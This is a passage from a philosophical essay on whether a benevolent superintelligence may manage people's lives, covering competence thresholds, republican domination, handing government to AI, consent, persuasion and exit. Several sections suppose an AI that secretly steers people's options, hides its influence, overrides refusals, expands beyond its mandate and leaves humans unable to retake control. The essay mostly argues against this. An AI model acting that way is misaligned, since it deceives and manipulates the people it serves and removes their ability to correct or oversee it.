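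The scale is odd even in hospitals, because a patient who understands an operation well enough to accept it would seem to understand it well enough to refuse it. Critics such as Mark Wicclair have argued that higher stakes call for stronger evidence of competence, not more competence. This seems the better view, and it removes the danger. A doctor who has talked to a frightened patient for ten minutes should be surer that she understands if being wrong about this would kill her. The infallible AI already knows whether the woman understands the device, and if she does, the size of the benefit gives it no further reason to question her competence.

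In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum treat competence as two rights: a power to alter claims, for instance by consenting, and a claim against paternalism. If these have separate grounds, a person could lack one and keep the other. Suppose the AI proposes a change so complicated that Marta can't validly consent to it. It doesn't follow that the AI may go ahead without her consent, because she may still be entitled not to have it forced on her.

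### A threshold that could move

The threshold might also rise because the world changes. Wikler saw in 1979 that the ability a person needs depends partly on how complicated a society is, and so on choices that other people make. He returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter about cognitive enhancement. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson 2009) quotes the chapter at length. Wikler says that people with mild disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to the city. The majority arranges city life to suit itself, then takes away the rights of those who can't cope, to protect them. He asks whether people engineered to be much cleverer would be within their rights to do this to the rest of us, presumably for humane reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes."

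Hanson, an economist, tests paternalists by arguing that anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should be willing to accept the rule of much better minds in the future. One reader answered "No." Many people would say the same, but reluctance to be ruled isn't an argument, and Wikler himself wonders whether we object only because we would be the ones ruled.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a similar possibility. Adults have the right to set up political institutions too complex for children to take part in. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right, even if their institutions excluded us.

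*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies to Wikler that classical liberalism lets the competent restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not let the enhanced do the same to the cognitively normal. This reply succeeds only if ordinary people would still count as competent once others are enhanced, and Wikler argues that they might not.

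Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal society in which safe enhancements are available to everyone, but a large group rejects them out of distrust and ends up far behind. He considers whether the state could treat their refusal as a sign of incompetence. He thinks this would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion, because people who resist evidence are being irrational, not failing to understand. He also thinks differences in ability need not become differences in rights as long as everyone can take part in social and political life, a condition that Wikler's city does not meet.

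The best answer to Wikler is that a benevolent superintelligence wouldn't need to build a society too complex for ordinary adults. A human majority gives something up when it simplifies contracts and tax forms for a minority, so it can at least claim that the burden is unfair. A superintelligence could run an economy of any complexity and still give each person a lease they can read. If it made everyday life too hard for people and then took charge because they couldn't cope, it would have caused the incapacity it used as its reason, like a landlord who removes a ramp and then evicts a tenant in a wheelchair for being unable to reach her door. The threshold for competence may reasonably rise when the difficulty is unavoidable, but not when the guardian chose to create it.

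### Beings of higher moral status

Perhaps a superintelligence would outrank us morally, as many people think we outrank animals. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. There would then be a second threshold of moral status above ours. Everyone above it would have equal status, and killing them would be harder to justify than killing us.

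Allen Buchanan denies that having more of the capacities people already have would give a being a higher moral status. He thinks a person with a better grasp of reasons, or a stronger sense of herself as an agent over time, would be an enhanced person and not a new kind of being. People already differ greatly in these respects, and no one concludes that some have a higher status. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right. But he points out that self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged as evolution enhanced capacities found in animals, so further enhancement might also produce something new. His examples are a kind of free will that people lack, and the ability to experience someone else's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

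Nicholas Agar also thinks there could be a status above personhood. If a status depends on a cognitive capacity, he argues, beings without the capacity won't be able to describe it properly, so our failure to imagine a higher status is weak evidence against it. He concludes that creating such beings would be bad and that we should avoid the risk. Thomas Douglas also rejects Buchanan's reply. He accepts that beings of higher status might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, but he doesn't think this settles the case against enhancing people.

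McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he says the idea of a single threshold, with every human being above it and every animal below, "seems too congenial to be true" and looks like favouritism towards ourselves. This is a fair warning about any threshold that we place just below ourselves.

Even if McMahan and Agar are right, the superintelligence gains no right to manage us for our own good. The examples concern whom one may sacrifice to save others, which isn't paternalism. A higher status would make it worse to harm the superintelligence, but it wouldn't make Marta less capable of running her life, and whether someone needs a guardian depends on that capability. People choose a dog's food and book its operations because the dog can't, not because they outrank it. If the dog could understand the operation and refuse it, its owner's superior status would be a poor reason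 to go ahead.

### Where children are going

Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* describes the Namuh, a society that an explorer supposedly discovered in the early 1700s. It has two classes, the strong and knowledgeable Tluda and the weak, ignorant Dlihc. Each household of Tluda gives its Dlihc protection and the necessities of life. The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards, and the description makes an ordinary family look like a caste system.

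One difference is that a child grows up to join the adults who govern her. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro (1999) argues that a young child doesn't yet have a settled point of view from which to choose, so overriding her doesn't set aside the kind of will an adult has. Adults also have a duty to help her develop such a will and not to prolong her dependence. Marta already has a settled point of view, and it remains an adult's even if the AI's is much better informed.

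Andrew Franklin-Hall (2013) considers the harder case of adolescents, many of whom reason about as well as some adults. Suppose a fifteen-year-old scores 75 and a man of forty scores 65. Most people think that her parents may keep her at school against her will, and that nobody may send him back to it. Neither the gap nor the threshold explains this, since she reasons better than he does and both score above 60. Franklin-Hall's explanation is that they are at different stages of life, and someone still preparing for adulthood can accept direction now and lead her own life afterwards. If her parents direct her until she is eighteen and she lives to eighty, she has 62 years to make her own choices, which their direction may improve. If an AI directs Marta from the age of forty until her death, she has no later period for its direction to prepare her for.

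A person's present incapacity can justify guardianship even if she will never be able to govern herself. A man with severe dementia will not regain that ability, but somebody still has to decide about his medicines. So a guardian can appeal to a person's development or to her inability to decide, but neither applies to an ordinary adult who understands what the AI is offering.

The superintelligence might cite Bostrom's comparison between growing up and becoming posthuman, and claim that it was raising Marta too. That would give the guardianship a purpose and an end point. But parents override a small child partly because she isn't yet competent to decide, and waiting until she is would harm her. Marta is already competent, so the AI can ask her, and the decision can wait. If she wants to become something greater, it can help her. If she doesn't, she has missed an opportunity, but she hasn't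 failed to grow up.

People have abused the comparison between adults and children before. *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* notes that Mill meant his principle of liberty only for people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children, and also whole societies he called "backward", where he thought benevolent despotism could be appropriate. Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India. An infallible AI wouldn't share his prejudices, but his example is a good reason to distrust any human, or any AI with only human judgement, who claims that a population of adults is immature.

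### AI as a mother

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed something close to this relationship. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that AI systems should have "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his view that people should stop trying to dominate AI and accept the role of a baby, because an AI that acted as their mother would be more likely to protect them. Hinton said a baby controlling its mother is "the only model" he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. American University's *Hinton and AI* (2025) quotes him on the alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." According to Entrepreneur, he admitted that he did not know how to build such AI.

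He was still making the case in 2026. A sceptical column in TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since, he argues, you can fire an assistant but not your mother. It also recalls his earlier warning that a superintelligence could control us as an adult controls a three-year-old, by offering sweets. Soon after the 2025 speech, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had objected that his framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

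Hinton wants to prevent AI from wiping people out, and an AI that cares for people as a mother does would certainly be better than one that kills them. But his model gives people very little control. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't refuse a bath, and it has almost no influence on what she decides is good for it. An AI with a mother's love for a baby would never abandon Marta, but it might well turn her into a gardener.

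The parent-child model looks better if the child is an adult. The mother of a forty-year-old sculptor may love her as much as ever and be sure that she would be happier with a garden and a pension. She can say so as often as her daughter will listen. But if she drugged her daughter's tea because her own judgement was better, she would have failed to understand that her daughter is now an adult, entitled to make her own choices.

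## Managed lives under a benevolent power

A superintelligence could secretly arrange successes for everyone, all the time. A mother who would never drug her daughter's tea might still do this for her by asking a gallery owner to buy one of her sculptures, or by speaking privately to the judges of a prize. The daughter would keep her character and her career, and would credit her success to hard work.

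Suppose the AI arranges Marta's circumstances for her benefit but leaves her love of sculpture alone. Her landlord decides not to sell the building that contains her studio. A train runs late, and she gets talking to the man she later marries. She makes large decisions every year, and the AI has already made sure that none of the options she might choose will turn out badly. She is happier than she would have been otherwise.

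### Dictators, protectors and robots

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines two such futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The "protector god" is almost all-powerful and maximises human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

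A protector god is a superintelligence that looks after people while hiding its existence from them. A benevolent dictator is more honest, since its subjects at least know who is in charge. Hiding also limits how much good the protector god can do. If no plane ever crashed and no child ever drowned, people would guess that something was looking after them, so it would have to allow some disasters that it could have prevented.

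In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take over all the work and forbid anything that might cause an injury. They treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails, and they make him content by operating on his brain. At the end the main character, Underhill, insists that he is perfectly happy, because he is afraid they will operate on him too.

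The robots know much less about wellbeing than the AI assumed here, which would understand why people climb mountains. But Underhill would have a reason to lie even if the robots made no mistakes, because anyone who lives under a power that corrects unhappiness has a reason to hide it, or to be afraid if the power can read minds.

The philosophers Price and Vold call the loss of autonomy under morally superior machines the "destination problem". They worry that AI might restrict us so skilfully that we don't notice, and ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". One of their examples is losing the freedom to favour our own tribe over strangers. They accept that losing a freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. Restrictions like these protect other people, so they aren't paternalistic. The restrictions on Marta are harder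 to defend because they protect only her.

### The slave with a kind master

Animals in a good zoo may live longer and eat better than wild ones, so the objection to the zoo can't just be that it treats them badly. For republican political philosophy, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, the problem is the keeper's power over the animals.

According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, someone dominates you in a choice if he has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if he never uses that power. He interferes if he removes an option, replaces it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. A slave whose master never gives him an order is still dominated, because he can spend his days as he likes only while the master lets him. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for her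 political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time, which gives her latitude but not liberty.

Such a power makes a person unfree only if it leaves them without enough security in the basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Underhill can't do with the robots.

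The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that on Pettit's view nobody could ever be free, since other people could always join forces against anyone. Pettit replies that a gang that might form one day is different from a master who already has the power and knows it. A superintelligence with power over everyone would be like the master.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it interfered only for their benefit. It would be a benevolent dictator, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A state's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, and people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that could outwit them. This would be true even if the superintelligence were always right, because republican theorists count unchecked power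 as arbitrary even when its holder always uses it wisely.

### Good motives and built-in limits

Anyone under a master's power can worry that the master will abuse it, and also that he has it at all. Pettit argues that the first worry shrinks as abuse becomes less likely, while the second remains however unlikely abuse is. If the AI is certain to act well, only the second worry is left.

It is hard to say how much this second worry should count. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that even a perfectly good God does not exist. He imagines a distant alien civilisation that could interfere in our lives but is so wise and kind that it would do so only when this was right. It would be strange to wish that these aliens didn't exist. This suggests that living under a perfectly good power that does nothing to you is at most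 a small loss.

Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something is still able to step in when that is right. But his clearest cases are a humanity that is about to destroy other civilisations and a parent who burns a child with a cigarette. In both, the AI would be stopping someone to protect somebody else. He also compares the AI to parents, but admits that what may be permissible with children may not be with adults. So his examples don't show that the AI should have the power to overrule Marta about her own life.

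A stronger safeguard would be an AI that couldn't act against us. Sparrow agrees that this might preserve our freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with fixed desires would count as an agent. The second doubt seems mistaken. As Luck says, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

But it matters what the AI is unable to do. An AI that could never act against Marta's interests could still turn her into a gardener, even if she refused, as long as that served her interests. The decision is hers only if the AI can't override her informed refusal. The AI must also be unable to remove that limit, because otherwise it would still have power over her.

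Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that the gap in ability between the AI and people is the source of the domination, so the usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials, can't remove it. If that is right, an AI that left everyone alone would dominate people just as much as one that arranged their marriages. Domination would then be a reason not to build such an AI, or to bind it, but it wouldn't help determine what an AI that already has the power should leave alone. For that, Marta needs other objections, such as Feinberg's right to run one's own life.

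### Handing over government

Most people already live under a power they can't escape, and human officials are not always benevolent. In *Against Against Handover* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AIs should replace humans or disregard their interests, from "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first but may serve them best by giving aligned AIs control. He sees the state as a service that supplies public goods such as order and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish better than people do, we would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

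He also thinks that human rule will become more dangerous. A would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. Once machines replace them, whoever commands the machines can seize power. So he suggests making military AIs loyal to democracy instead of to any official. Bolder versions of the idea include an AI president and a personal AI delegate that you can overrule, which votes as you would if you were better informed.

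This is a good reply to Sparrow, because the alternative to a kind AI might be a cruel general with a robot army. But it supports much less management than Marta gets. A service helps people achieve goals they already have, and dustmen don't decide what you should throw out. An AI that governed on these terms would put out a fire in Marta's studio, but it wouldn't choose her husband or talk the judges into giving her a prize.

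The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control. Such an AI might decide that Marta has the wrong goals, and then it could no longer justify its actions as a service to her.

Dean Ball rejects the idea of managed lives under a benevolent power in a lecture given at Harvard and adapted for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He works at OpenAI but says the views are his own. He describes a "silent consensus" that humans will inevitably give up their primacy in the world, which could happen without any AI rebellion. If a company run by AI beats its rivals, and human managers only slow it down, the managers have every reason to hand over control. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but together they could leave people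 comfortable and with no control over where they are headed.

Ball resists partly on the grounds that human beings built civilisation, so it belongs to them. This argument is weak against a voluntary handover, because the owner of a farm may hire a manager. His better reason is that a person keeps her standing as a citizen even if her neighbour has better judgement, and a machine's better judgement shouldn't change that. This second argument is close to the idea of a competence threshold.

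But that argument supports protecting individuals, not preserving human primacy. Marta has one vote among millions and doesn't steer her country now, so she could in principle keep all her rights under an AI president. Somebody has to enforce those rights, though. If only the AI can, she has them only as long as it chooses to respect them, like the slave with the kind master.

### Management that nobody notices

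Marta never finds out about the AI, and she feels as free as anyone. If only experiences matter, she has lost nothing.

Pettit thinks that someone can dominate you without your knowing. If you later learned of their power over you, you would recognise that you had been badly placed all along. Kolodny thinks the more basic complaint is about being made another person's inferior, which requires the people involved to be aware of the difference in power. On his view, a hidden AI doesn't make Marta its inferior. He also holds that this kind of inferiority can exist only between human beings. He allows that being under an alien power may be objectionable, but considers it a less obvious wrong.

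A weaker form of hidden influence already exists. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican liberty because they can influence people's thoughts and behaviour subconsciously, and people have limited power over them. Unlike these systems, Marta's AI acts for her good, but she has even less say over it.

Marta would probably mind if she knew. A hedonist can answer that only the news would hurt her, so the AI should keep quiet. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in "Death" (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way round. Similarly, Marta would be upset about what the AI had been doing for twenty years, not just about learning of it. Her distress doesn't prove that she was worse off, since people can be upset by things that did them no harm. But it shows that she cares about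 something besides how her life feels.

The AI's reason for hiding is also suspect, because secrecy is most useful to it for getting around Marta's objections. If she would accept its help, it could usually just ask her. There are exceptions, since knowing about a placebo or a surprise party can spoil it, but she could agree in advance to some surprises without knowing the details.

### Taking back control

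In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that "once the computers got control, we might never get it back". Sparrow quotes this for its picture of humans surviving as pets, but people may also find it practically impossible to resume control, even if nothing opposes them.

Suppose a town has 100 engineers who can run its waterworks, and an AI takes over. Three engineers retire each year and nobody trains to replace them, since there would be no work for new engineers. After 34 years none are left. The council still has the legal right to take the waterworks back, but doing so would leave the town without water. As Rost puts it, a formal power to override the AI is not enough if people no longer have the practical capacity to use it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives an example from a fictional 2028, in which an army of superintelligences obeys a human oversight committee but makes nearly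 all the most important decisions.

Rost also explains how an AI with a limited job could acquire a much larger one. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well. It might act beyond its mandate in a pandemic, and people might approve afterwards because it saved lives. Because policy areas overlap, an AI in charge of health could also find reasons to get involved in housing. People might consent to each step without deciding to hand over everything.

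This argument concerns what would probably happen, and there is no managed society to test it on. The Slow Panic's *The Solved World*, an essay about comprehensive management by a superintelligence, adds that losing control over outcomes erodes people's motivation, but notes that applying controlled studies to whole civilisations is a large extrapolation.

If the AI is infallible and always benevolent, people will never need to take control back for their own safety. They might still want to, and their grandchildren, who never agreed to the arrangement, might want to even more. An AI that respected this wish could help people keep the skills they would need, for example by having human crews run the waterworks for one month a year. The Slow Panic objects that any freedom the AI has decided to preserve is only a comfortable "enclosure". That seems too strong if people demanded the freedom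 and the AI can't withdraw it. But skill alone would not give people that kind of freedom, because the crews could take over only if the AI let them in.

People who aren't sure that the AI is infallible have a much stronger reason to keep these skills. They can hand over more later if they hand over too little at first, but they may be unable to correct the mistake of handing over too much.

### Three degrees of management

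A power that catches people when they fall is very different from one that writes their lives for them.

| Degree | What the AI does for Ines | Objections with most force |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded floor | Cures diseases, keeps her from destitution and rescues her if she calls | Dependence on the AI, and the risk that the floor keeps rising |
| Steered options | Decides which flats, jobs and people she comes across | Manipulation, and lack of independence |
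| Arranged outcomes | Makes sure that she gets a certain job and marries a certain man | All of these, plus deception if it hides its part and the loss of achievement |

The floor interferes least, and for most people it would probably do the most good. It needn't override anyone, since few people would refuse a world without malaria. It also resembles the kind of state Pettit thinks could avoid dominating its citizens, one that can't stop people leaving, has to treat like cases alike, and makes its laws under the citizens' shared control. Someone who dislikes a decision by such a state can put it down to bad luck and not to a hostile will. An AI could easily follow public rules that were the same for everyone. Sharing control of those rules with people would be harder, for the reasons Rost gives.

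An AI's minimum protections can also expand into broader control. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" AI, in Conn's summary, interferes as little as necessary to stop anyone creating another superintelligence, yet it holds back technological progress forever. An AI that protects individuals from disaster would end up managing their lives if it counted any life worse than the one it could provide as a disaster.

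If the AI can predict Ines perfectly, steering amounts to arranging, though it seems gentler because she still makes every choice herself. Suppose she is looking for a flat, and the AI shows her five of the 100 available. There are more than 75 million possible lists of five. A human letting agent can only guess which flat she will pick from a given list, but the AI knows, so it can search for a list from which she will pick the flat it wants her to have. It could do the same with jobs and friends.

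The AI could avoid this by letting Ines set the rule for making the list. If she asks for the five cheapest flats within a mile of her work, the AI may still know which one she will choose, but it hasn't picked the list to produce that choice. She can look at the other 95 or change the rule. A human agent who hid the best flats from her would be manipulating her, not advising her, even if the agent did it accurately and for her own good.

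At the third degree, she cannot change the outcomes the AI has chosen for her. If she turns down the job, the AI arranges another offer from the same firm in the spring, and if she avoids the man, it arranges for him to move in next door. An AI that knew her well enough would seldom need a second attempt, so she might never feel trapped. But it would treat her refusals as obstacles to work around, and she would never learn that it had noticed them.

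## Consent, refusal and exit as limits on a benevolent AI

An AI that needed Ines's consent would have to accept her refusals rather than work around them. It could find her the flat, the job or the cure, but it would go ahead only if she agreed. Doctors already follow a similar rule, and they can do so without settling what wellbeing is. The rule would be harder to apply to a superintelligence, which could predict her answer without asking, offer her things no human can understand, and perhaps talk her into anything.

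### Actual, prior and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is the agreement a person gives now, and it changes what other people may do. In the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase, it can turn "a trespass into a dinner party".

A person can consent in advance and mean that consent to hold even if she later objects. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast while the Sirens sang and to ignore him when he begged them to let him go. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements while they are well, asking their doctors to treat them in a later episode even if they refuse.

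Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person hasn't given but would give in other circumstances, for example if she were awake or knew more. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on it.

Prior consent seems a reasonable ground for overriding a later refusal when it is narrow and short. Suppose Leo, who gambles too much, asks the AI to block his betting account for thirty days and to ignore him if he changes his mind. On day twelve he demands access. The AI should probably refuse, because he foresaw this demand and can decide again in eighteen days. If he wants to withdraw his balance to pay for his daughter's operation, the AI should let him, because that isn't the demand he was guarding against.

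A Ulysses contract with a superintelligence should have a stated scope and end point. Otherwise, an AI that persuaded Marta one evening to let it change her whenever it saw fit would never have to ask her again.

### When hypothetical consent counts

David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Most people think doctors may give it because she would have agreed. One well-known objection is that hypothetical consent is not a kind of consent. Another is that appealing to it is unnecessary, because the patient would have agreed out of a wish to live, and that wish already justifies the transfusion.

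Enoch answers the second objection by comparing consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble, and its solubility can still be the best explanation of what it does in a cell. Similarly, one patient might agree to a transfusion out of fear of death and another to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible either way, it matters only that they would agree, whatever their reasons.

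Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on what actual consent is for. Sometimes it protects people from alienation, or having to live against their own deep commitments, and sometimes it protects their sovereignty, or their right to the final say on a matter. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused the transfusion, one because of a fear of needles that he wishes he didn't have, and the other because she is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is. He thinks that doctors may treat the first patient, and that treating the second is at least more troubling. Hypothetical consent can therefore replace actual consent when the concern is alienation, as long as it reflects what the person deeply cares about.

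Hypothetical consent can't stand in for sovereignty. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but it is his dinner, and it makes no difference that he would choose otherwise under better conditions. He says that, in the same way, a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it suited everyone's deepest commitments.

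So if Marta were unconscious, the AI could treat her as she would have wanted, but while she is awake it has to ask. It also can't treat the consent of an imaginary atheist Ruth as Ruth's own, because the idealising has removed the commitment that matters most to her. Asking still matters even when the AI can predict perfectly that someone will say yes. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking.

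Sovereignty may not be absolute. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may treat the anxious man to save his life if he is conscious and refusing. But neither Marta nor Ruth is dying, and the AI can ask for their consent with almost no effort.

### Options beyond human concepts

Consent to medical treatment normally has to be informed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that hardly fit our concepts. Since no human can give an example, he illustrates the idea with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

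In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can say where food is but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another, the humans may do only things that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If he is right, neither actual nor hypothetical consent works in this case.

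The antifungal is the easier case. Few patients understand how a general anaesthetic works, but they can consent to one because they know what it is for and what might go wrong. Similarly, an AI could tell Marta how a result would affect everything she cares about, ask her to agree to it, and then use means she couldn't understand.

That won't work for travel near the speed of light, where the ants can't grasp the result either. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor argues against the common view that ignorance and false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, Marta could autonomously accept an offer she didn't understand. But even if her decision is autonomous, the AI might not be entitled to rely on it. For example, a landlord who knows that his tenant can't read the language of the lease shouldn't hold her to its strangest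 clause, even if she signed freely.

The AI should therefore leave such options alone, at least for people who haven't asked for them. These people may miss something wonderful, but unlike the ants with the fungus, they won't lose anything they already value.

### Persuasion

Current AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In three of them, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again.

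Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something neutral did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who started out opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

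This is far from being able to persuade anyone of anything. About half of the opponents weren't persuaded, the stakes were low, and the persuaders were strangers. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

The AI's advantage probably came from how many claims it could make, and this matters more for consent. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A rule against lying would therefore not be enough to protect consent, because an AI could also win agreement by overwhelming someone with true statements.

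A superintelligence might be able to get people to agree to any proposal. Suppose half of its proposals to Marta fit her values. Without its influence, she accepts 80 per cent of those that fit and 20 per cent of those that don't. When she says yes, the chance that the proposal fits is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. If the AI can raise both rates to 99 per cent, that chance drops to 50 per cent, the same as before she answered, so her yes is no longer evidence that the proposal fits her values.

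Consent gives permission as well as evidence of what is good for someone, so a man with poor judgement can still lend you his car. It is supposed to let Marta decide. If the AI can produce either answer at will and uses that power to get a yes, the AI has decided for her, and her consent seems invalid. Merely having the power is different, just as a hypnotist can invite you to dinner without hypnotising you.

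The AI would have to restrain itself in ways Marta could rely on. She could decide in advance how it presents an offer, such as on one page that she reads at her own pace, or through a friend who has studied the proposal. It shouldn't choose its words by predicting which ones will make her agree. Before making a large change, it could wait several months and ask whether she still wants it. The follow-up results suggest that much of the agreement a single conversation produces would fade during the delay, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

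Refusal needs fewer safeguards against manipulation than consent does. If the AI hoped a person would agree and she refused, it plainly didn't manufacture her answer. The abstract of *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes consent as extremely important and often suspicious. With a superintelligence, that suspicion should apply mainly when a person agrees. The AI should also drop the matter after a refusal until she raises it again, because if it asked every morning, she might eventually agree only because she was tired.

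### Entering and leaving

A person who consents to something can usually change her mind. That is difficult in an experience machine, because she doesn't know she is in one. In Nozick's 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose again, which helps them more than an exit button they wouldn't know to press.

| Arrangement | How the person gets out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit on request | She asks to leave | Useless if she has forgotten entering or no longer wants to leave |
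| Scheduled return | The AI brings her out on a date she chose, with her memories and old outlook, and she decides again | It interrupts a life she may be enjoying |
| Permanent entry | She doesn't | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Scheduled return seems the best of these. Before entering, she should also understand that she may lose the wish to leave, and she should have tried a shorter stay.

Marta's month as a gardener also has to end automatically, because the gardener is delighted and would never ask to stop. The restored sculptor then has to make the decision. On the last day the gardener may beg to stay. The AI can hold her to the agreement for the same reason that it held Leo to his, though she loses more than he does. If she had been a gardener for thirty years, the sculptor's instructions would carry much less weight, so trials should be short.

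Some people will already be in a state they can't want to leave. The AI's response should depend on whether they have lost the ability to decide or only have different desires. The woman on the pleasure device may be too blissful to consider any question. If so, she is below the competence threshold, and a guardian should decide as she would have. She had refused the device, so the guardian should take her off it.

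But if the AI has turned Marta into a gardener against her will, she can still make her own decisions, and she doesn't want to go back. Changing her back by force would repeat the original wrong, so the AI may only offer to do it. An AI that acts without consent can thus create a situation that nobody may put right, which is a strong reason to require consent beforehand.

People might also want to leave the AI's care altogether. A right to leave means little unless they have somewhere tolerable to go. If the AI supplies all the medicine, for example, someone who leaves could die of appendicitis.

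### A test for assistance

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) formally defines "tolerable". It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. The lives open to a person depend on her resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in. Some of those lives meet a minimum standard for basic capabilities such as health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment. She also judges lives by her own considered values, which may have several dimensions that can't be measured on a common scale.

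An interaction with an AI is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It leaves her at least one life above the minimum.
2. For each of the best lives that were open to her, it leaves one that is at least as good by her own values on every dimension.

Suppose Ines cares about climbing and family, and her best available lives score (8, 3) and (4, 9) on them. An AI that replaced both with a life scoring (7, 15) would raise her highest total from 13 to 22, but it would fail the second condition because no remaining life gives her 8 for climbing. Under this condition, even an enormous gain in one thing she values can't make up for a loss in another. The sums of happiness and autonomy could not guarantee that.

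A permissible action assists a person only if it improves her basic capabilities or opens up a life that is better by her own values. A voice-controlled speaker gives most people an extra option without doing either, so London and Heidari count it as only a weak benefit.

They contrast assistance with coercion, deception, domination, exploitation and unjustified paternalism, and their conditions help to explain some of these contrasts. An AI that forces Ines to give up climbing by threatening her family stops her from living a life she values. They treat information as a resource, so an AI that hides a job vacancy from her also reduces her options.

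For paternalism they give an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One, distracted, steps onto the wrong train, and the other pulls him off. This is justified because the friend

- knows what he would choose if he were well informed;
- knows that he is missing a fact that would change his choice;
- has no time to tell him; and
- imposes a burden no greater than the risk of letting him go.

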